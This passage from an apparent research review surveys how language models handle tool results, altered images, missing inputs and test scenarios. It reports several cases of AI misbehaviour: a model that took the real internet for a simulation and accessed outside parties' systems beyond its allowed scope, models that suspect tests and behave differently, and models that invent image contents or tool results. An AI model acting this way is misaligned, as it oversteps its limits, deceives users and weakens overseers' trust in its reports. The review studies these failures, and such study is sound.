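This was typical. The table gives results for the four post-trained models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. A fifth model, which had only been pretrained, produced too few usable answers under two versions of the instructions to include in the comparison.

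| Model | Kept its correct answer when the tool was wrong | Followed a correct tool when its own answer was wrong | Repeated the tool when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |

The models followed the tool most of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The low figures in the first column do not by themselves prove that the models weighed the evidence badly, because tools are usually right in practice and nothing in the false results showed that they were false. The first prompt also required a best guess, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer should give it up when a tool that is nearly always right reports something else.

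Other results are harder to explain as sensible weighing. The three versions of the instructions did not differ in their information about the tool's reliability, yet the share of correct answers that a model kept varied by 7 to 15 percentage points between them. Qwen kept the most of any model under one version and the fewest under another. When Varlamov and colleagues formatted the same value as a passage from a document search, Qwen repeated false values 35 points less often and Llama 11 points less often, while the other models showed no clear change. Llama also became 12 points less likely to follow correct values, so for that model the new format mostly reduced reliance on the supplied value, whether or not it was correct.

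In two of the four model families, the correct answer still ranked near the top of what the researchers could read from the model's internal activations, even as its output followed the false result.

### Training a model to resist wrong tools

A method can easily make a model ignore a bad tool by making it ignore all tools. Varlamov and colleagues therefore counted a method as successful only if the model kept more of its correct answers without becoming detectably less likely to follow a correct tool.

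The researchers tried two kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the right answer, while direct preference optimisation trains it to make the right answer more probable relative to a wrong one. Half of the training examples contained a correct tool result and half a false one, so always trusting or always distrusting the tool would have failed on half of them. The researchers tested each model only on questions they had left out of its training.

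Both methods succeeded with Llama and Gemma and failed with Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers kept by 14.3 points for Llama and 17.0 points for Gemma, which also became better at following correct tools. Preference optimisation produced smaller gains of 5.8 and 9.3 points. Fine-tuned Qwen followed tools more often whether they were right or wrong. Fine-tuned Mistral mostly learned to follow tools less often. It kept 41.8 points more of its correct answers, the largest gain of any model, but became 27.6 points less likely to follow a correct tool.

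Even the successes were limited. After fine-tuning, Gemma still abandoned about three quarters of its correct answers. Counting prompts as well as training, 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method also made models less likely to decline to answer when they should have, either after a tool error or on an unanswerable question. Fine-tuned Mistral became 57.7 points less likely to decline after a tool error. For the trained models, one likely reason is that every training example had a right answer.

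Prompts produced similar trade-offs. When told to trust its own knowledge if it was confident, Llama kept its correct answers 32 points more often, but it followed correct tools 9 points less often and declined to answer after errors 54 points less often.

### Evidence from larger models

Varlamov and colleagues ran one test on a larger model, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. When a tool gave a wrong answer, the model kept only 21% of its correct answers, though this was more than any of the small models kept. It followed correct tools 96% of the time. When a tool error left it without an answer, it declined to answer only 44% of the time, less often than the small models did. This is a single model from a later generation, so the differences may not be due to size.

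Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, tested some larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and got different results. They asked each model the same question twice, once telling it to use only its memory and once telling it to use only its tools. The two answers differed 14.1% of the time for GPT-4o and 83.2% of the time for one model with 8 billion weights. Mathematics and science questions produced the most conflicts.

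They then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve the disagreement. By their measures, GPT-4o had a 41.9% chance of choosing the answer from memory when the tool's answer was right, and a 41.7% chance of choosing the tool's answer when memory was right. It showed no general preference for tools. Three of the smaller models almost never chose the tool's answer, whereas Varlamov and colleagues found the reverse in models of similar size.

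The two experiments set different tasks, which may explain why their results differ. In MemToC, the tool's answer was already written in the context, and the model had to produce its own answer from its weights. Cheng and colleagues wrote out both answers, so copying from the context could favour either. Their models also had to operate the tools themselves, and a model that had misused a calculator might have had good reason to discard the result. A preference for tools therefore seems to depend partly on how the model encounters the conflict.

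These figures may not apply to the strongest current systems, because MemToC included no commercial model and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. Some evidence suggests that more capable models still defer. Varlamov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and Vemuri in which agents overwhelmingly adopted a tool's output despite having access to information about its reliability. According to that study's title, stronger models deferred more.

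### Counting legs from memory

With images, the more familiar failure is the opposite one, in which stored expectations override the input. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known things, such as giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked models to count. The five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, and 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. About three quarters of all their answers about altered images gave the familiar answer, such as four legs for the puma.

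Telling the models to rely only on what was visible in the picture raised accuracy by less than two points. Removing the background, or in some cases cropping the picture to the part in question, raised accuracy by 21 points. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by more than four. The models did worse when the picture contained more cues to what its subject usually looks like.

To find where the evidence was lost, Vo and colleagues tested a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, on a separate set of animals with four or five legs. A probe on the output of the part that processes images could tell the two apart 95% of the time, and a probe on the last layer of the language model could do so 89% of the time. But the model's own answers were right only half the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly every animal with five legs. As with the tools, the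 activations contained information that would have corrected the answer, but it had too little effect on the output. The model also had trouble counting when expectation wasn't a factor, and could tell four plain rectangles from five only about 66% of the time.

In another experiment, Vo and colleagues showed models labelled examples, including a five-legged animal, before asking about a new one. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes disputed the labels, even those stating that someone had verified the count. When the researchers added a hint that the new animal had an unusual number of legs, o4-mini gave the familiar count in only 13% of cases, down from 97%, but its accuracy reached only 8%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61% with the same help, though some of that gain may have come from guessing "five" based on the hint and the example. Models can also reject information given only as text,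 as when Google's Gemini 3 disputed the current date.

Later models do better on this test. GPT-5 scored 30.72% when Vo and colleagues added it to their results. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists 30.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.0% for ByteDance's own model. The card lists 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 16.02% in the original study, so scores from the two sources are not strictly comparable.

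The original test also included some hard pictures, such as Go boards on which the models had to count 18 or 20 lines. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the counts small and the altered parts clearly visible. It used 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures to test people as well as 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
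|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | not listed here | 64.6% |

On altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors were the usual count. If the models were simply bad at counting, their errors should have been spread over more numbers. The models did worse when a part was missing than when one was added. When a picture had one part fewer than usual, as with a three-legged animal, they gave the usual count about two thirds of the time.

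Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the commercial models might do better in ordinary use. But turning reasoning on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points. Warning all the models that some images had been digitally altered raised accuracy on those pictures by 4.3 points.

The models' response to the warning is informative because relying on expectations is sometimes correct. Suppose one animal picture in a thousand shows a fifth leg, and a model misreads the number of legs 5% of the time. If it reads "five", there is still only about a 2% chance that the animal has five legs, so an ideal reasoner with the same error rate would answer "four". People can trust their eyes because they rarely misread a clear picture. If a warning raises the share of altered pictures to one in five, the model's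 same reading makes five legs about 83% likely. A reasoner weighing the evidence should therefore respond strongly to the warning, but the models barely responded.

### Why models copy tools and overrule pictures

Models tend to accept a false tool result but disregard what an altered picture shows, even though both contradict what they learned in training. One difference is that a tool result usually states the answer in words, so the model only has to repeat it. When a picture of a puma has been altered to change the number of legs, the model has to count them, but it can answer "four" from stored knowledge without counting.

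The picture also helps produce the expectation that makes a model miscount. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, accuracy hardly changed, so the models were not taking the usual count from the name in the question. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Recognising the animal seems to lead the model to expect its usual number of legs. In Barua and colleagues' formula, this expectation would appear in $e_V$, the effect of the image, instead of in $\pi_0$, the model's leaning before it receives the image. A model could therefore give images plenty of weight and still answer "four" for a picture of a five-legged animal.

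Alzahrani and colleagues also found that models paid more attention to the relevant parts of a picture when they answered correctly, 35% more in one model and 20% more in another. Artificially increasing attention to those parts raised accuracy by 3.3 points across the open models. The gain is small, but the intervention added no information, so the models must already have had some evidence they were not using.

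### Following a tool and tracking the world

Copying new input and overruling it can both produce correct answers most of the time. A model that gave every animal its usual number of legs would do very well on normal photographs without examining them, and one that repeated every tool result would do well as long as its tools worked. To tell whether either model is tracking the world, we have to ask how its answers would change if the world were different.

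For the weather in Oslo, this depends on two connections. Let $r$ be the probability that a change from rain to dry weather changes the tool's result, and $d$ the probability that a change in the result changes the model's answer. If the weather can affect the answer only through the tool, and there are only two possible results and answers, then

$$P(\text{answer changes with the weather}) = r \times d$$

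The second factor, $d$, is input dependence. A model that copies its tools has a high $d$, even when the tools are wrong. With $r = 0.95$ and $d = 0.9$, the product is about 0.86, so the answer changes with the weather about 86% of the time. If the service breaks and returns "rain" every day, $r$ and the product both fall to zero. The model still uses its input as before, but that input no longer depends on the weather. With an altered photograph, $r$ is high because the extra leg is visible in the picture, but $d$ is low.

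Copying therefore connects an answer with the weather only while something else keeps the tool reliable. A model that merely copies has no way to notice when that connection fails. Stored knowledge could help. If a service reports snow in Oslo in July, a model that knows the city's climate has a reason to query the service again or consult another one. This uses stored knowledge to check the input rather than replace it.

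When a model cannot tell which source is right, it can at least report that they conflict. The two people who judged sample conflicts for Varlamov and colleagues generally preferred answers that reported the conflict. But none of the 120 answers that the researchers checked after a false tool result mentioned one. When Llama was instructed to point out conflicts, and to answer "unknown" when it was unclear which source was right, the rate at which it followed correct tools fell from 88% to 24%. Without such an instruction, the person asking about Colonel Potter sees only the name McLean Stevenson and cannot tell that the same model would have answered Harry Morgan on its own.

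## How models judge whether their input is real, fictional or a test

A model that answers "McLean Stevenson" because a tool returned that name has at least treated the tool result as a report. But much of the text in a model's context doesn't report anything. The sentence "It is raining in Oslo" could come from a news page, a short story or a scenario that researchers wrote to test the model. The tokens would be the same in each case, but only the news page would be evidence about the weather. The model has to infer which kind of text it is reading before it can use the sentence to answer a question about Oslo.

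People rarely have to infer from the words alone whether a text is real or fictional, because they know whether they picked up a newspaper or a novel. A model has only the rest of its context to go on, such as a publisher's name, the style of the writing, or the special tokens that mark a message as a tool result. These clues help, but whoever writes the context can fake them. In the MemToC experiment, Varlamov and colleagues put false answers where a real tool's output would have gone.

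Suppose a model gives a probability $g$ to a text being a genuine report, and an invented text would carry no information about the weather. Then

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{text}) = g \, P(\text{rain} \mid \text{genuine report}) + (1-g) \, P(\text{rain})$$

In the earlier October example, a report from a reliable service raised the probability of rain in Oslo from 40% to about 93%. A model should assign rain a probability of about 93% if it treats the report as certainly genuine, about 67% if it treats the report as equally likely to be genuine or invented, and 40% if it treats the report as certainly invented.

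### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and it replied that the year was still 2024. Karpathy described the exchange on X. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), he offered news articles, images and screenshots of search results, and the model answered that he was trying to trick it. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*, drawing on a TechCrunch report, adds that the model called the images fake. It had no internet access at that point. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date and apologised once it could search.

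Some suspicion of users is reasonable, since people do fake screenshots, but the model started from a wrong assumption about the date. Developers stop collecting training text months before they release a model, and people then use the model for months or years. Nearly every conversation therefore takes place after the training text ends, so a model whose text stops in 2024 should treat a later date as likely even without evidence from the user. If it starts almost certain that the year is 2024, a page from November 2025 will seem more likely to be forged than genuine. A second page from the same person adds little evidence, because anyone who forged the first could also have forged the second.

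The search results changed the model's answer, perhaps because they came through a channel that Karpathy did not control, or perhaps because they contained more evidence. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the same pages in the user's message in one trial and as tool results in another.

Gemini 2.5, an earlier Google model, made a similar mistake. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user quotes a note from the model's reasoning that dates in 2025 were far in the future and probably came from a faulty system clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised and then wrote that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

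Models can still doubt that their input is real when they have working search tools. In February 2026, another user posted summaries of Gemini 3's reasoning from conversations in which it had search results. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had treated the news snippets as possible satire because they carried dates in 2026 and referred to a second Trump term. When the user asked about the most surprising events of 2026, the model considered whether the user wanted a forecast written as news. Developers put the current date in the prompt to prevent this kind of confusion, but in another conversation the model took the date as further evidence that someone was testing it.

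The user found that Gemini 3 nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually. Those answers depended on the search results, so input dependence was high. But if the model treated the results as part of a scenario, its answer was about the scenario. Similarly, an actor who says "It's raining" on stage is not reporting the weather, even if it is raining outside the theatre. The summaries are only weak evidence that the model treated the results this way, because the reasoning a model writes may not match the process that produced its answer.

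All these cases are anecdotes, and people tend to post strange or funny conversations. The cases show that models make this mistake, but not how often. Google has since released Gemini 4.

A person who comes home after months at a remote research station may be astonished by the news but probably won't think all the newspapers are satire, because they know roughly how long they were away and expect to have missed things. A model has no comparable sense of elapsed time, because its weights are the same on its first day of use and a year later. It is more like a patient waking from a coma, who doesn't know how long it lasted but can work out that time has passed. A developer could train a model to make the same inference without teaching it any particular date.

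### Suspecting a test

A model that suspects a test is often right, because developers and outside evaluators put models through large numbers of invented scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its studies, which tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research.

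Recent models often consider in their reasoning whether they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs of one alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Every one of those runs was a test, so the model was right to consider that possibility. The figure does not show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, and without that rate we can't judge how well it distinguishes the two. If it also suspected a test in 96% of ordinary conversations, its suspicion would be uninformative, whereas a rate of 1% would make it an excellent detector. Lewis's condition for seeing is similar, since it requires different scenes to produce different experiences.

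The rate also depends on how realistic the test is. When UK AISI built a more realistic imitation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

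Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of suspicion in its models' activations. By this measure, awareness of being tested affected Mythos 5.2's behaviour in a larger share of test conversations than it did for three earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous forum writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

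Evidence from everyday use is more limited. Willison (2025), a programmer, quotes Gemini's reasoning during what looks like a routine task, reviewing another model's comments on Gemini's code. The reasoning includes the line "If the user is testing me, I need to crush this."

Suspecting that the input is a test need not make a model's answer less accurate, since an arithmetic problem has the same solution whether or not it is part of a test. The suspicion matters more when the right action depends on whether the people and systems described in the context exist.

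### Taking the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models had misjudged what was part of a test. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the real internet open to them, and they gained access to outside parties' systems. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing the real internet as an elaborate simulation. When real companies' security scanners responded to its actions, it reasoned as if they were scripted parts of the exercise.

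Anthropic later showed the tool results from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Nobody had asked it then whether the results were real, which may explain part of the difference, but it described the results as belonging to the simulation in 72% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence when shown each result separately, but it interpreted the same results differently in the context of the instructions and its own earlier text.

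Anthropic's researchers also reran the model from points in the transcript after adding clearer signs that the system was real. From one of these points, the added signs raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. It abandoned its original plan only when it read an explicit statement in the tool output that the machine was on the public internet. The third working condition for perceiving requires an internal state to guide what a system does. Here, the subtler signs changed what the model wrote about its situation but had little effect on its actions.

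*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that recreated a separate incident from UK AISI's own testing. In these experiments, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that real people were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

A model that has concluded that its surroundings are simulated can easily dismiss evidence that they are real as a sign of a good simulation, because a good enough simulation would produce the same evidence. Gemini 3 dealt with Karpathy's articles in much the same way. In the formula, $g$ has fallen close to zero, and any evidence that might raise it has to come through context the model already distrusts.

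Anthropic's guidelines allow Claude to point out a suspected test, but they also call it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real", in a passage that cheema quotes. Following this advice would limit the harm from a wrong guess, but would not make a model better at telling a simulation from reality.

### Signals that assert something about the present

Someone who sees rain through a window doesn't normally have to work out whether the view is a report, a story or a test. In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) include this feature in a proposed design for machines with a functional form of sentience. They call a signal assertoric if the system treats it by default as showing how the world is now, and cannot easily ignore it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them appear to differ in length, even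 to a person who has measured them. Pain in a finger can likewise persist when the person knows that the finger is unharmed.

An assertoric signal does not dictate what the system concludes. The system also keeps a Reality Model, which represents the current state of its environment. It weighs each signal against this model by their reliability, much as an ideal reasoner weighs a tool result against stored knowledge. To keep track of reliability, it attaches what Demin and colleagues call an Epistemic Tag to each signal. They write the resulting choice as

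$$D(S, E(S)) = \arg\max_i \big( f_i(S) \, E(S) \big)$$

where $S$ is the signal, $f_i(S)$ is the score of one possible interpretation of it, and $E(S)$ is the tag. As written, a tag that is a single positive number cannot affect the choice, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the highest score highest. The idea works if each interpretation has its own tag. Suppose a page from 2026 scores 0.8 as current news and 0.2 as satire. With equal tags, the system takes it as news. If the tag is 0.1 for news and 0.9 for satire, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, and the system takes it as satire. Gemini 3's reasoning summaries describe roughly this outcome.

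Much depends on how the system learns its tags. Demin and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate how likely the first network's representations are to be correct. The second network could learn by comparing senses, as a person does when looking to see what made a sound, or by checking that the scene changes as expected when the system moves. When neither check is possible, they suggest trusting signals less if the system failed to predict them, because false signals from noise inside the system are often harder to predict than real ones.

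That last rule would work badly for news. Reports of unexpected events are surprising because the world has changed, and a model that distrusted them for being surprising would repeat Gemini 3's mistake. Checking sources against each other is more promising and closer to what settled the argument with Karpathy.

Demin and colleagues also require signals to be qualitative. Among other things, this means that the system represents each signal by its similarity to the other signals it can receive. A language model can learn from text how colours resemble one another, but this would not count, because they consider it information about how people perceive colours. Even a model that always knew which weather reports to trust would therefore not meet their definition.

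Current language models do not reliably treat tool results as showing how the world is, or tag them correctly. Gemini 3 could explain away one article after another, whereas nobody can make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal by reasoning about them. The small models in MemToC repeated false results, with no effective tag to stop them. The program that runs a tool could attach a time, a source and a record of past accuracy to each result, but if the tag is written as text, the model still has to decide whether to believe it. Demin and colleagues propose tags that would come from a separate network that reads the system's own activations, so a user could not forge one simply by typing it into the prompt.

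## Answers about images and results that were never supplied

A tag that records an input's reliability helps only if there is an input. Photographs sometimes fail to upload, programs drop attachments, and tools return blank results, as the weather service did in case (d). When this happens, a model that depends on its input should report that the input is missing.

Researchers can directly test whether a model's answers depend on its input by removing the input. Any specific detail in the answer must then come from the weights or the rest of the prompt, so researchers can recognise an invented answer without knowing the right one. But the test only shows what a model does when its input is missing. A model that invents a description of an absent photograph might still use a photograph that it receives.

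### Describing pictures that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, without supplying any images. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray", and others were about plants, paintings, circuit diagrams and satellite views. The researchers call it a mirage when a model describes the absent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is missing. This goes further than misdescribing a detail of a real picture, because the model proceeds as if a picture had been supplied.

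The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On average across the categories, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Each of the following answers would look competent by itself. Gemini 3 Pro read the number "BYR 3342" from an absent Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in an absent crowd. Asked about tissue on an absent microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each citing features typical of that tissue. One model identified an absent celestial object as Saturn, another identified it as Mars, and a third identified it as the Moon.

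The exact rates are less certain than the examples. GPT-5 judged the answers and checked only whether each one mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a confident answer that described nothing visual would also have counted as a mirage.

The rates also depended on the prompt. Researchers who test models on images often tell them to rely on the visual evidence, and with this kind of instruction most of the models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. Models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through the interfaces that developers use, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage.

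Both additions imply that an image exists, which gives a model some evidence that one does. A person told that an envelope contains a photograph will believe it until they open the envelope. The models' context contained no image, but they did not treat its absence as evidence against the prompt.

To see what kinds of medical findings a model invents, Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image, 200 times each. Every prompt falsely stated that one image was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often. Asadi and colleagues describe this as a skew towards alarming interpretations. It may partly reflect the model's training data,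 since people often publish medical images because they show something wrong. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

### High scores without images

Developers measure how well models understand images with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks with the images or videos removed, and calculated

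$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

On average, the models retained 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The medical benchmarks were generally the easiest to answer without images.

This ratio makes the models look better at answering without images than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD benchmark consisted of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so random guessing would score 50%. MicroVQA's questions about microscope images have five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% on MicroVQA without images and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the 20 points for guessing from both accuracies lowers the mirage score to 57%, which is still a large share.

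For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. The last column of the table shows how two of the models did on the remaining questions with the images.

| Model and benchmark | Random guessing | Without images | With images | With images, remaining questions |
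|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 20% | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA | 20% | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 25% | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

High scores without images show that many of the questions can be guessed. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that the models ignore images they receive, and the scores are not evidence of it. Both models did much better with images. On MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of the questions that all three models had failed without images, far more than guessing would explain. On MicroVQA, however, both models were close to chance on the remaining questions, so the images helped little where the text had not been enough.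 Gemini 3 Pro's figures in the table imply mirage scores of only 47 to 55%, well below the average reported for all six benchmarks.

Asadi and colleagues then trained a small language model, with three billion weights, that could not accept images. Its training data was 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions left out of its training, it outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

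The model cannot have learned to read X-rays, because it never received any. It learned which answers tend to be correct for which question wordings in ReXVQA, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked. The result is strong evidence against using that benchmark to measure how well a model sees, but it is little evidence of how models compare with radiologists at reading scans.

Another experiment compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 a question without its image. One prompt didn't mention that the image was missing, while the other explained that it had been removed and asked for a best guess. The model generally scored lower when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess relies cautiously on the text, while a model that behaves as if it has an image invents a suitable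 one, drawing on associations it would not otherwise use. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which telling a text-only model to imagine seeing a scene slightly improved its answers.

The comparison involved only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked it to write out its reasons, so the missing image was not the only difference between the prompts. Still, the result matters to benchmark designers, who often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model to guess. This check can miss questions the same model would answer correctly if it assumed there was an image.

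### Guessing from the words or inventing a picture

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) proposes that mirages arise in two ways. In the first, called textual bias, a model answers from the wording of the question alone, as it may when a long description of a patient's symptoms is enough to suggest a diagnosis. In the second, the wording leads the model to form an internal representation of a picture that does not exist, called a spurious image, and the model answers from that. A short question about whether a scan shows pneumonia offers little to go on, so the model would have to rely on a spurious image.

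They looked for signs of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, on questions where the models did have an image. They first compared each model's answers with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said that it could not answer without the image. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the models' activations. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they rephrased each question four times and paired answers about the same image that had different labels.

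On VQA-RAD, linear probes predicted the label correctly 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier given only the text of the answers was correct 62% and 59% of the time, so the activations contained some information about the label that this classifier could not find in the wording. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes were correct only 57 to 68% of the time.

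Probes trained on the difference between a model's activations with and without the image did far better, reaching 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the labels also came from comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

The labels can also misclassify answers that depend on the image. A model might examine a scan, find what it would have guessed anyway, and give the same answer as it would without the scan. That answer would count as mirage-like even though a different scan would have changed it. A better test would be to replace the scan with one that supports a different answer and see whether the model's answer changes.

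The evidence for two mechanisms comes from how much the text of a question helps. Ben-Levi and colleagues measure this as

$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

Here $a^*$ is the correct answer, $Q$ is the question, and $Q_\emptyset$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" A positive value means the question's text makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the text of VQA-RAD questions tended to make the correct answer less likely. The models still gave many mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD, and 98% of these answers were to questions that another AI model had classified as unanswerable without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that spurious images probably produced most of these answers.

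That inference is indirect, because a model with few clues might make a poor guess from the text. Li and colleagues read Othello-GPT's board out of its activations and altered it to check whether the answer changed, but Ben-Levi and colleagues did neither with a false picture. They call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and describe their main evidence as correlational. If spurious images exist, they meet the third working condition for perceiving, because they guide what a model writes, but they fail the first, because they do not depend on anything the model has received.

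### Mirages in later models

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported a similar test of GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, and measured how often the model attempted an answer anyway. It did so 88.8% of the time when the prompt imposed a strict format, such as a single integer, and 54% of the time when the format was more flexible. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, attempted an answer about 34% of the time in both cases.

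OpenAI found that the increase came partly from the model prioritizing formatting instructions. A reply of one integer leaves no room to mention a missing chart. But GPT-5.2 still answered more often than GPT-5.1 when more flexible prompts allowed it to mention the problem. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these rates may not apply to its current ones.

Mirages were still common in research published in 2026. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 samples, including unrelated and blank images, and found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports rates of 45 to 88% for models given blank or wrong images. Further training reduced these rates sharply, and most of the remaining mirages occurred when the wrong image was of the same kind as the correct one, such as a different chest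 X-ray.

A wrong image is harder to detect than a missing one. If someone uploads another patient's X-ray and asks whether it shows a fracture, a model can examine it and answer correctly. But neither the model nor a doctor could tell that the X-ray belonged to someone else unless something in the question or the image indicated it.

### Results from tools that never ran

An agent can also report the result of a search or a program that never ran. After a failed search, a model can still honestly answer from its weights if it reports the failure. If it presents that answer as something the search returned, it has invented a search result.

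OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on questions that required web browsing, with a browsing tool that returned an error every time. The model's deception rate was 9.1%, about the same as GPT-5.1's 9.4%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was far higher with missing charts, probably partly because a failed search leaves an error message in the context, whereas a missing image may leave no trace. The tests differed in other ways too, so it is unclear how much the error message helped.

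Tests with broken tools also don't show how often users encounter the problem. OpenAI ran automated monitors over a large sample of real conversations from before the release of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The monitors classed the model as deceptive in 1.6% of cases, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This category included false claims about which tools had run or what they had returned, as well as invented citations and overconfident answers, so invented tool results would account for only part of the 1.6%. However, the monitors relied on the model's written reasoning and may have missed some cases.

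Whether an agent invents a result can depend on the program around it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong answers from 13 mostly older models. The share involving fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Hermes 3. Such programs usually make a model stop generating after it requests a tool, but the one in this study did not. Among the commercial models' wrong answers, 469 came from runs in which no tool was executed. In 462 of those runs, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The program accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the tool, so the answer stated a result the model had predicted.

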